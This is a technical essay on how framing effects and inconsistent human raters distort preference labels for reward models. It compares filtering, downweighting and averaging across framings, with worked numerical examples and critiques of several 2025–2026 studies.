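### When frame-followers want something else

The figure of 75% describes 40% of the raters. For a designer who thinks the other 60% have no preference that should count, Goldin and Reck treat it as the end of the analysis. Anyone who thinks they do have preferences needs to know how those preferences differ. Let $Y^*$ be 1 for a rater who really prefers A and 0 for one who prefers B, and let $C$ be 1 for a consistent rater and 0 for a frame-follower. Then

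$$E[Y^*] = E[Y^* \mid C=1] - \frac{\text{cov}(Y^*, C)}{E[C]}$$

The share of all raters who prefer A equals the share of consistent raters who prefer A, minus a correction. The correction is the covariance between preferring A and being consistent, divided by the share of raters who are consistent. It is zero if consistent and inconsistent raters prefer A equally often, and positive if consistent raters prefer A more often.

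If only 20% of the frame-followers really prefer A, they add 12% of all raters to the 30% who always choose A, for a total of 42%. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.132, so the correction is 0.132/0.40 = 0.33, and 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42. The correct reward gap is −0.32, but discarding the labels that fail gives +1.10. The reward model therefore scores A higher even though most raters prefer B, and collecting more labels won't change that.

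Discarding gets the winner right only if more than a third of the frame-followers prefer A, and we can't tell from the data whether they do. If none of them do, the true share preferring A is 30%, and if all of them do, it is 90%. These bounds are the shares who chose A without and with the tag, so discarding picks one point in the range of possible answers without narrowing it.

Without monotonicity, the bounds widen to between 20% and 100%, and even a majority under both frames may be misleading. If 20% of raters always choose A, 40% choose it only with the tag, and 40% choose it only without the tag, A wins 60% of the choices under each frame. But if everyone whose choice depends on the tag really prefers B, 80% of raters prefer B.

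Goldin and Reck describe two ways consistency can become linked to preference. One is that a personal characteristic can affect both. For example, raters who know a subject may be better at ignoring the tag, and may also prefer A because they notice it is more accurate. Economists have used experts' choices as a guide to what other people would want, and a designer may be happy to do the same. But that designer would do better to recruit experts openly than to get them as a by-product of a filter.

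The other link is effort, since a rater may read past the tag only when the difference between the answers matters enough to them. If A's supporters care much more about that difference than B's do, the consistent group will contain too many of A's supporters, even if both sides are equally well informed.

### Correcting for who gets dropped

Matching uses what the designer knows about the raters. It assumes that consistent raters and frame-followers with the same observed traits have the same preferences on average. The designer estimates the preferences of consistent raters within each group and then weights the groups by their size among all raters. Here is a version of the tag example in which half of the raters know the subject:

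| Raters | Choose A without the tag | Choose A with the tag | Consistent | Consistent raters who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the subject | 54% | 94% | 60% | 90% |
| Don't know the subject | 6% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| All | 30% | 90% | 40% | 75% |

Knowledgeable raters make up half of all raters but three quarters of the consistent ones. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the estimate from 75% to 60% and the reward gap from 1.10 to 0.41. Matching can't correct for traits that the designer hasn't recorded. If the recorded traits don't predict who is consistent, the weights and the estimate stay the same, even if the frame-followers want something different.

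A decision-quality instrument is something that makes people less susceptible to the frame without changing what they prefer. Goldin and Reck's suggestions include varying time pressure, making the frame less prominent, and asking some people to memorise a ten-digit number before they choose, which would make them more susceptible. For a rating task, the designer could give a random half of the raters more time:

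| | Normal time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A without the tag | 30% | 34% |
| Choose A with the tag | 90% | 74% |
| Consistent | 40% | 60% |
| Consistent and prefer A | 30% | 34% |

In this invented example, extra time turns 20% of all raters from frame-followers into consistent raters. The share of all raters who consistently prefer A rises by 4 points, so 4/20, or 20%, of the newly consistent raters prefer A. This is direct evidence about some of the people the simple filter would have dropped.

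The remaining 40% of raters follow the tag even with more time. If they resemble the newly consistent group, another 8% of all raters prefer A, which brings the total to 42%. That resemblance is a guess, but a designer can try several time limits to see whether preferences keep moving in the same direction as more raters become consistent.

The method also requires that extra time makes nobody less consistent and changes nobody's preference. The second requirement may not hold for raters who build their preferences on the spot. With more time, such a rater may form a new preference, which the designer would mistake for one the tag had been hiding.

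### What happened with a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied their approach to enrolment in a 401(k) retirement plan at a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998, the firm stopped asking new employees to opt in and began enrolling them unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% under the old policy and 85.9% under the new one. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

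The share of all employees who preferred to enrol depends on what else one assumes:

| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three only, without monotonicity | At least 35.0% |
| All four | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and consistent employees like enrolment at least as much as the others | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences whether or not they are consistent (matching) | 75.0% |
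| All four, and a behavioural model in which employees resist the default when the choice matters enough to them | 69.2% |
| All four, and consistent employees have the same preferences as the others | 77.7% |

The data are evidence against the assumption in the last row. Groups with more consistent employees also tended to have a higher share who preferred enrolling. Employees who earned over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those who earned under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. Looking only at consistent employees therefore probably overstated support for the plan.

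Leaving out the employees who followed the default didn't overstate the share who wanted to enrol by much. Matching lowers the estimate by about 3 points, and the behavioural model lowers it by about 8. The two methods differ far more about the employees who followed the default. Matching implies that 70.9% of them wanted to enrol, and the behavioural model implies 56.1%. Both are majorities, so the overall share is a majority under either method. In the tag example, there is no evidence that most frame-followers prefer A, and they make up 60% of raters, enough to reverse the result.

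Goldin and Reck also had an outside check on their estimates. The employer's contributions became the employee's property only after two years, so people who expected to leave early had less reason to enrol. Groups whose members tended to stay for two years had the highest estimated preference for enrolment, and this relationship accounted for over 90% of the variation between groups. Designers of rating tasks rarely have a comparable way to check what their raters want.

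### Filtering raters in a safety dataset

Ghafouri and colleagues examined how filtering raters would change the harm ratings in PluriHarms. Few prompts in that dataset are near-duplicates, so they measured consistency indirectly. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as child harm and privacy, and the researchers kept the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, they calculated the variance of the scores within every theme that had at least five rated prompts. They divided this by the variance expected in a random set of the same number of prompts scored by the same person.

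Ghafouri and colleagues compare how much a rater's scores vary within a theme with how much they vary across unrelated prompts. They interpret a low ratio of the first to the second as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as suggesting weak or absent ones. Raters below the median ratio gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than raters above it, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so their labels make harmful requests look less harmful.

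The two halves differ by 13.19 points, which their abstract describes as a shift of over 13 points from filtering. But dropping the less consistent half would raise the whole group's average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The paper also reports that filtering changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its appendix. There, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded whether the majority scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which suggests that the reported 18.6% combines the effects of two opposite filters. If so, the relevant figure for a designer who wants to drop inconsistent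 raters is 11.3%. Some of those verdicts would probably also change after dropping a random half of the raters, because a small shift in scores can change the verdict on prompts that average near 50.

The measure itself has a more serious problem. It treats variation within a theme as inconsistency, but PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts on the same subjects. Consider two raters who score five prompts from one theme, in order of severity:

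| Rater | Scores | Variance | Ratio if random sets have a variance of 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 80 | 0.06 |
| Discriminating | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1,000 | 0.80 |

Both raters could give exactly the same scores again a month later. Yet the measure places the discriminating rater close to someone who clicks at random, even though this rater does better on the reason half of the test. It places the strict rater, who gives the mildest and worst prompts almost the same score, among the most consistent.

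This could explain at least part of the correlation of −0.65. A rater who finds nearly everything in a theme harmful will give scores that bunch near the top of the scale, which raises the average and lowers the ratio. A more lenient rater can use more of the scale to distinguish between items. Lenient raters would then tend to have higher ratios even if their judgement were stable. Researchers could test for instability by checking whether raters with high ratios also change their scores more often on repeated or reworded prompts.

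If the ratio partly measures how well people distinguish between requests, filtering on it will drop some of those best able to tell a borderline request from a dangerous one. A reward model trained on the remaining labels may learn to treat both as dangerous.

Raters' traits barely predict this ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues tested age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion and three psychological factors, among others, on 97 raters and 2,216 combinations of rater and theme. The variances they report imply that about 51% of the remaining variation was between themes and only 11% between raters. Inconsistency on this measure seems to depend more on the theme than on the rater, which weakens the case for dropping raters and means that matching on such traits would barely change the result of a filter based on this ratio.

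They did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings. Whether the filter improves one is, as they acknowledge, an open question.

### What the reward model then has to guess

Framing most easily changes a rater's choice when the choice is close, so discarding the labels that fail tends to remove labels for close comparisons. The reward model must still score similar answers when the language model produces them, and it does so by extrapolating from clearer cases, which may not contain the necessary information.

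For example, let accuracy add $a$ to an answer's score and politeness add $c$. Raters agree that an accurate, polite answer beats an inaccurate, rude one, and their labels fit a gap of 3, so $a + c = 3$. They are less consistent when they compare an accurate, rude answer with an inaccurate, polite one, so the designer drops those pairs. The remaining labels fit equally well whether accuracy accounts for all 3 points or politeness does. On the dropped pairs, the gap is $a - c$, which could be anything from +3 to −3. The reward model will still assign a gap to these pairs, but its value will depend on the network's earlier training and the details of the fitting procedure.

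A test set that has gone through the same filter will not reveal the problem. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that judge text and other media, removed 15% of its samples because labellers could not agree on the better output, and another 23% for unsuitable criteria. This makes the correct answers more trustworthy, but a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark is weak evidence of how it handles the kind of pair the benchmark left out.

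Disagreement between raters also doesn't show that a label fails, because two people can disagree about a pair every time someone asks them, under every frame. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that predictions tailored to individual raters were considerably more accurate than predictions of a consensus, so at least some of the disagreement follows a pattern. A designer who drops items because raters disagree will remove real differences in values along with the noise.

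### Studies of filtered preference data

Several studies support the idea that cleaner labels make better reward models. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulations that reward models made worse choices as more of the comparisons were corrupted, and it suggests filtering out ambiguous samples. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models learned faster and generalised better from preferences it classed as robust than from ambiguous or non-robust ones. But even if clean labels are better than noisy ones, a designer may not gain by discarding the noisy ones, because that leaves less data.

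*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a model that evaluates other models' answers, separates the two effects. Its developers, for instance, had a reward model select 20,000 examples and compared them with 20,000 chosen at random from the same dataset. Selection helped a great deal on some datasets and much less on others, so they decided for each dataset whether to filter it.

*WorldPM* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Filtering preference data from the question-and-answer site Quora with an existing reward model raised the new model's score on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, from 69.0 to 85.4. Filtering data from Stack Exchange raised it only from 84.4 to 84.9. On a test of agreement with human preferences, even the Quora score rose only from 60.2 to 62.2. The filter may have taught the new model to judge as the older one did, which helps more on some tests than on others.

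Filtering can also change which tasks the data cover. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined five public preference datasets. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen answer that a reward model also preferred and scored highly. The result was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five. Llama and Qwen models trained on it did slightly better on average but worse at following instructions and writing code. The share of information-seeking prompts fell from 48.6% to 28.5%, and the share of reasoning prompts from 19.0% to 5.8%.

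Djuhera and colleagues then added back 17,000 pairs on maths and code and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning, accepting prompts of only average quality for the last group. The new set was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and it raised the Llama model's average score from 53.96 to 56.04. They trained language models directly on the pairs, so the result doesn't measure reward-model quality. But it suggests that a designer should count how many pairs a filter removes from each type of task and relax the filter where too few remain.

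Some developers reverse suspect labels instead of dropping them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept a pair when two reward models both agreed with its label and otherwise swapped the preferred answer. When people checked the results, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. When a single older reward model was the filter, they agreed with only 57% or 61% of the reversed labels, depending on the model. At 57%, reversing a label is hardly better than chance, and dropping the pair would lose almost nothing.

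All of these filters check a label against a reward model's scores, but they don't test whether the rater would make the same choice under a different frame. If the reward model has learned the frame's bias, filtering with it makes the bias in the labels worse. In the tag example, a reward model trained on tagged labels scores A 2.20 higher than B. Used to filter labels from 100 tagged raters, it would keep the 90 for A, including 60 from frame-followers, and discard the 10 for B, which are the only labels Goldin and Reck's method would keep.

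## Giving failing labels less weight

Many failing labels are probably still useful. A rater who leans towards tagged answers, for example, may still notice when one contains an error. Instead of dropping such labels, a designer can keep them in the training data and give them less weight. Researchers use "downweighting" for two common ways of doing this, which can have very different effects.

### Loss weights and the rationality parameter

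The simpler way is to multiply a label's loss by a weight. Suppose the labels for A on one pair have a total weight of $W_A$, and the labels for B have a total weight of $W_B$. If $g$ is the reward gap, the loss is

$$L = -W_A \ln \sigma(g) - W_B \ln \sigma(-g)$$

The slope of this loss is $W_B\,\sigma(g) - W_A\,(1-\sigma(g))$, which is zero when $\sigma(g) = W_A/(W_A+W_B)$, so the best-fitting gap is $\ln(W_A/W_B)$. If every label on the pair gets the same weight, the weight cancels and the gap doesn't change.

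The other way is to change the assumed link between gaps and choices. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model adds a rationality parameter, beta, which says how closely choices follow the gap:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\beta g)$$

Now the best fit has $\beta g$ equal to the log-odds of the choices, so the gap is the log-odds divided by beta. If 80% of raters choose A, the gap is 1.39 when beta is 1 and 5.55 when beta is one quarter. A low beta means that raters choose almost at random even when one answer is much better, so an 80% majority has to come from an enormous difference in quality. A designer who lowers beta for every label because the raters seem unreliable ends up with larger gaps, and unless the penalty on the language model changes too, the model moves further from its starting behaviour. (Papers on Direct Preference Optimization also use the letter beta, but for the strength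 of that penalty.)

The two methods are easy to confuse because they start out the same. This table shows how hard one label pushes the gap towards the chosen answer, depending on how far ahead that answer already is:

| Current lead of the chosen answer | Ordinary label | Loss weight of ¼ | Beta of ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

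At a lead of 3, a label with a beta of one quarter pushes harder than a label the designer fully trusts.

In the tag example, suppose the designer has identified the frame-followers by showing raters both versions, and treats their labels in each of these ways. The reward gaps come out as follows:

| Treatment of frame-followers | Tagged labels only | Untagged labels only | Equal numbers of both |
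|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 2.20 | −0.85 | 0.41 |
| Loss weight of ¼ | 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Beta of ¼ | 2.09 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Discarded | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With equal numbers of tagged and untagged labels, giving the tagged ones a loss weight of one quarter leaves A with 68% of the total weight, for a gap of 0.76. With tagged labels only, lowering beta hardly helps, because all the frame-followers chose A and training on unanimous labels keeps widening the gap even when beta is low.

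If each rater gave only one label, the designer can't tell which raters followed the frame. The closest substitute is to give a quarter weight to all 160 labels that matched the frame, including 40 from consistent raters. A then gets 66% of the weight, and the gap is 0.65.

None of these figures estimates how many raters prefer A. A coin flip decided which way the frame-followers chose, so their labels split evenly in the combined data. Giving those labels more weight only moves the result closer to a tie. As with discarding them, A stays ahead even if most frame-followers really prefer B.

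Lower weights make more sense when a label is unreliable but still informative. If raters err independently, the best way to pick the better of two answers is to weight each vote by the log-odds that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, a little under a fifth as much. A rater who guesses at random gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. The rule doesn't hold when raters share a frame, because their errors are then no longer independent.

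### Why the weight has to depend on the choice

Giving all the labels for one item the same positive weight can't change which answer has more support, and neither can giving them the same beta. If a tag pushes most raters towards A, a designer who detects the problem and gives the whole item less weight still has data that favour A.

This is exact only when the item's gap can change independently of other items. In a real reward model, items share features, so lowering one item's weight gives the others more influence. Suppose 100 labels favour an expert tone 80% of the time and another 100 favour it 40% of the time. Together they favour it 60% of the time, but giving the first hundred a quarter of their weight lowers that to 48%. The model's scores on the distrusted items then depend more on the other labels, which helps if those labels are free of the same bias.

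Weights that depend on which answer the rater chose can reverse the result on a single item, so the result can depend on whether a detector correctly identifies the biased answer. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer for every one who chooses the unbiased answer, so the biased answer has 75% support. If the detector gives the biased choices a weight of 0.1 and the unbiased choices 0.9, the weighted totals are 0.3 and 0.9, and support for the biased answer falls to 25%. If the detector misidentifies which answer is biased, the same labels give totals of 2.7 and 0.1, and support rises to 96%.

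### Letting a language model look for bias

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a detector of this kind. They asked a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that a rater's choice reflected a cognitive bias, and set beta for each label by the formula

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which beta falls to one half, and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. On the larger of their two datasets, they used $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.40$. Beta is then 0.95 when $D$ is 0.30 and 0.05 when $D$ is 0.50, so the method is close to a filter, with intermediate values of beta only in a narrow range around the threshold. They describe beta as a weight, but their loss puts it inside the logistic function. The difference matters little when beta is close to 0 or 1.

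The judge scores the chosen answer as well as the question. One of the paper's examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate and say whether she is more probably a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Raters get a low beta for picking the second answer and a high beta for picking the first.

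The study used two datasets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke bias. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 30,000 cases, and the study used 29 types of bias from it. The study reduced each question to two answers, one correct or least biased and the other showing the bias.

No human raters labelled these pairs. By default, the researchers created three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer on every question. They trained a reward model on these labels, starting from Mistral-7B, and then trained a language model to maximise its scores. The table shows how often the resulting model gave the correct answer on CogBias:

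| Biased labels for each correct one | Beta fixed at 1 | Beta set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the language model was right 42.4% of the time. Fixed betas of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as a fixed beta of 1, and so did random betas, as expected from the algebra, because none of them systematically favours the correct answer. The fall to 1.8% shows how training amplifies a majority. A quarter of the labels were correct, but a language model that maximises its score gives the higher-scoring answer nearly every time.

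On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, against 9–10% for the baselines. That was 8.3 points above the original model, but the test had only 21 questions and that difference wasn't statistically significant. The method also raised the accuracy of a second model, Qwen3-8B, on CogBias from 45.8% to 60.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

Another BRU experiment tested whether the judge needs to see which answer was chosen. The model was right 54.6% of the time when beta depended on the chosen answer, but 9.4% of the time when beta depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke bias. A fixed beta did slightly better than that, at 9.9%. Setting beta by question could not overturn a biased majority because it treated all labels on the same question alike.

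The results depended heavily on how accurate the judge was. On BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking gave the biased answer the higher bias score in 98.0% of pairs. On CogBias, a small Mistral model did so in 82.2%, after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types it tended to score backwards and inverted its scores on those. The trained model's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four where the judge was less than 55% accurate. The baseline was right only 1.8% of the time, so a poor judge had almost no room to do further harm, though Horter and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that it did none.

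They also added noise to the judge's scores until the judge was only 57% accurate. On average, beta still moved further in the right direction when the judge was right than in the wrong direction when it was wrong. They did not train new models with the noisy scores, so the check doesn't show how much accuracy would have remained.

In the main experiment, every question had the same three-to-one majority for the wrong answer, so the information about which answer was right had to come from the judge. The baselines did not include a reward model trained on the judge's own verdicts, which might have done as well. The experiment shows that a capable judge can overrule a biased majority, but not that combining a judge with human labels is better than using the judge alone.

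The questions also had right answers, or at least answers that the datasets' creators had scored as less biased. Most value judgements have no comparable answers to use for testing the judge or choosing $k$ and $\theta$. If a rater prefers a comforting answer to a blunt one, a judge might call that an emotional bias or a reasonable view of what the user needed. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but respond that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence applies much better to the Linda problem than to a preference for comforting answers.

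### Weights from agreement between raters

Most weighting methods look for signs of unreliability in the labels themselves, without a theory of bias. A common sign is disagreement with other raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses it in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

RGPO starts by estimating the true verdict on each comparison (A, B or a tie). It then estimates how often each rater gives each label for each true verdict, and uses these rates to improve the verdict estimates. It repeats these two steps until the results settle. A rater's reliability is the average probability that their label matches the inferred verdict. The designer then drops the inferred ties, and each remaining comparison gets a single winner.

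A weight enters only after this. RGPO calculates the entropy $H$ of the votes on each comparison, with reliable raters counting for more. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. In the version behind their main results for Direct Preference Optimization, the loss weight is

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh(1 - H)\big)$$

With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51. Even the most divided comparison keeps a weight of one half. Each comparison has one winner and one weight, so the weight can't change which answer wins.

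Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so they treated a label's position in the list of annotations as if it were a person. They trained language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and measured how often these beat older GPT-4 models on two automated benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (with a correction for length) and Arena-Hard. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on MultiPref:

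| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Direct Preference Optimization | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| With weights but without inferred verdicts | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| With inferred verdicts but without weights | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| With both (RGPO) | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Most of the gain came from the inferred verdicts. They also raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from 12.3% under simple voting to 29.0%. Both methods drop ties, so RGPO is partly a filter. When the researchers used $1-H$ as the weight, which gives evenly split comparisons zero weight, the AlpacaEval 2 result fell to 35.54%, no better than ordinary training. They attribute the drop to lower weights overall weakening the training signal.

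The gains were uneven. With Qwen2.5-7B on MultiPref, the Arena-Hard result fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest recovery was with a training method called SimPO on HelpSteer2, where Llama's Arena-Hard result rose from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it had scored before preference training.

A designer worried about framing should be careful about weighting labels by rater agreement. In the tag example, if the raters were equally reliable, RGPO would give the tagged comparison, with 90% for A, a weight of 0.74 and the untagged comparison, with 70% for B, a weight of 0.56. The tag produces agreement, so RGPO would give more weight to the comparison that the framing influenced more.

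### Weights from disagreement with the model

Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so there are no other raters to agree with. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compare each label with the model they are training instead. Their weight $w$ is the probability that the label reports the true preference rather than its opposite. If $p$ is the probability that the true preference points the way the rater reported, then

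$$P(\text{label as reported}) = w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

This is the formula for randomly flipped labels, with a separate flip rate, $1-w$, for each comparison. It differs from both a loss weight and beta. At $w = 0.5$ the label has no effect on training, and below 0.5 it counts as evidence for the answer the rater rejected.

Training begins with ordinary Direct Preference Optimization and a weight of 1 on every label. The method then lowers the weight of any label that conflicts strongly enough with the model, retrains, and repeats. A penalty keeps the other weights at exactly 1.

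If every label has its own weight, the data alone can't determine which labels are wrong, because reversing every label and replacing each $w$ with $1-w$ would fit equally well. Luo and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most labels are reliable and starting from a model that treats them as correct. They warn that this starting model may favour the wrong answers if flips depend on features of the answers, even when only a minority of labels are flipped. In the tagged data, the starting model would favour A by 2.20, so the method would treat the ten labels for B as suspect.

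The table shows the difference in their simulations using two error measures, averaged over flip rates of 10 to 40%. Relative error measures the direction and strength of the estimated preferences, while angle error measures only direction.

| | Relative error, ordinary | Relative error, weighted | Angle error, ordinary | Angle error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.632 | 0.381 | 0.383 | 0.378 |
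| Flips that depend on a feature | 0.666 | 0.526 | 0.591 | 0.566 |

With correct labels, the angle error was about 0.15 in both settings. The weights recovered much of the lost strength but very little of the lost direction, and direction determines which answers win.

A single label is also limited evidence of whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true reward gap $g$, and started from even odds of a flip, would have a $1/(1+e^{|g|})$ chance of misjudging whether a label was flipped. That chance is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Frames have most of their effect on close comparisons, where flips are hardest to spot.

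The method did well with random flips in real training. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons and had a reward model judge its answers against those of a model trained on the original labels. With 30% of labels flipped, ordinary training won 34.5% of these contests and weighted training won 55.1%. But weighted training also won 52.8% when they flipped no labels, so repairing the flips they introduced can't explain the whole advantage. The method lowered the weight of 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. This experiment did not test flips that depend on a feature.

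### Weights from a trusted sample

A designer with a small set of trusted labels can use it to decide how much the rest should count. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models this way in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They gave each training comparison a starting loss weight of 1, trained the reward model, and measured its loss on the trusted set. They then calculated how that loss would change if each comparison counted slightly more or less, adjusted the weights, and trained again.

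Their main training set was 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. One trusted set contained science, maths and coding comparisons, labelled by qualified people or by checks of mathematical correctness. On unseen comparisons of this kind, ordinary training gave a loss of 0.6631, hardly better than the 0.693 from guessing. The learned weights reduced it to 0.5572.

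The method also helped with unreliable sources. When Driss and colleagues added comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the weights undid the damage in almost all cases. They then added 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human labels. Gemini's labels on the full Arena set matched the human ones 68% of the time. The mixture did better than either source when the weights were learned, but no better than the human labels alone when the weights were equal.

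To reduce computation, the researchers trained a simple formula that predicts a comparison's weight from its text. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters, and a formula learned from 45,000 human comparisons worked on the full set.

This method moves subjective decisions about which data are good into the choice of the trusted set, although Driss and colleagues present it as a way to avoid those decisions. If a designer collected that set through the tagged interface, the method would learn to give more weight to labels that follow the tag, and the reward model's loss on the trusted set would fall as the model became more biased.

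### Agreement and framing can rank raters in opposite orders

Suppose raters judge 20 pairs, and a designer puts an "expert-written" tag on the better answer in ten of them and on the worse answer in the other ten. Of the raters, 60% always choose the tagged answer and 40% always choose the better one. The tagged answer wins all 20 pairs. The two groups then look like this:

| Raters | Choices that match the majority | Choices that stay the same when the tag moves |
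|---|---|---|
| Follow the tag | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Choose the better answer | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Raters who follow the tag score perfectly on agreement and the others score no better than chance, but these results are reversed on the framing test.

More elaborate models of raters also have this problem if they estimate reliability from the same choices. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each rater a beta between −1 and 1, and aims to estimate the betas and the rewards together. A negative beta reverses a rater's choices, which helps when a rater reliably picks the worse answer. But reversing the sign of every beta and every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the formula alone can't determine which group of raters to believe. If the designer decides by trusting the majority, the model will treat the raters who followed the tag as reliable, because they are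 the majority here.

Ghafouri and colleagues would base reliability on whether a rater answers consistently when questions are repeated and reworded, and they suggest that partly consistent responses may be useful with a suitable weight. They also object to treating all failures as differing only in their amount of noise. Giving failing labels a weight of one quarter does this, because it treats a rater who has no view the same as one who builds a preference on the spot.

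It is still unclear whether weights of this kind improve a reward model. The method of Driss and colleagues suggests an inexpensive way to find out, since the trusted set can be small. In one of their experiments, setting aside 250 specialist comparisons as the trusted set and adding the rest to the training data worked better than adding them all. A designer could collect a few hundred comparisons under several frames, keep those whose winner didn't change, and use them to learn weights for a much larger dataset. The designer would also have to record which frame each rater saw, because the formula predicts weights from text and would miss a tag that appears only on the screen.

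## Averaging approval over several framings

A designer who has collected the same comparison under several frames can average the results. In the tag example, 30% of raters choose A without the tag and 90% choose it with the tag. The average is 60%, which fits a reward gap of ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. This method uses every label, and the designer doesn't have to classify any rater. But the designer still chooses which frames to include and how often to show each one, and here that choice can decide whether A or B wins.

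### Collecting labels under several versions

The designer writes two or more versions of an item that differ only in presentation, and a random draw decides which version each rater sees. The designer then works out the share of raters who choose A under each version and takes the average of those shares, $\bar p$. The reward model trains on this probability instead of a single winner, so the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of $\bar p$. (Averaging the two gaps instead of the two shares gives 0.67, a figure that a regression with a frame term can also produce.)

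If each comparison gets only one label, approval can't be averaged across framings for a single item. Assigning framings at random still helps, because the reward model averages over similar items as it trains. The framing's effect then resembles random labelling errors, as the effect of screen position does when positions are shuffled.

Each rater can instead judge both versions, which doubles the number of labels but shows whose approval changes with the framing. Raters may remember their first answer, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend sessions days apart for the most thorough studies. Showing each version to different people avoids the memory problem, but a difference between the two groups can then look like an effect of the framing.

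Ghafouri and colleagues propose using paired framings as a diagnostic on 10–15% of items, but their cost estimates also help show what averaging would cost. If different raters see different versions, the only extra cost is writing the additional versions. Having the same raters judge both versions of 200 items adds $100 to the $5,000 labeling task in their example, and doing so for every item would add $5,000.

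By one estimate, 1,000 pairs of versions take perhaps two to four hours of skilled work. That is 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which might be enough to skim versions that a language model drafted, but hardly enough to check that the two mean the same thing. Frames in the task instructions or the screen layout take much less work, because the designer can write each version once and use it for every item.

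Under their rules, both versions must make the same request or present the same content. They may differ in word choice, sentence structure or technical vocabulary, but neither may add or remove anything of substance. For example, "Is the response helpful?" can be paired with "Does the response assist the user effectively?", but "Is the response accurate?" can't be paired with "Is the response accurate and complete?" because the second question adds a criterion.

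Some of the pairs they call valid are questionable. They accept "harmfulness" and "dangerous" as two wordings of one question, though they note that the words may trigger different associations. A racist joke can be harmful without being dangerous, so a rater who scores it differently on the two questions may be answering both correctly. Averaging those scores would treat two judgements as one.

### Why an equal average moves towards one half

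Let $c$ be the share of raters who are consistent and $q$ the share of those who prefer A. With equal numbers of tagged and untagged labels, half of the frame-followers' labels go to A and half to B, so

$$\bar p = cq + \frac{1-c}{2}, \qquad \bar p - \tfrac{1}{2} = c\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

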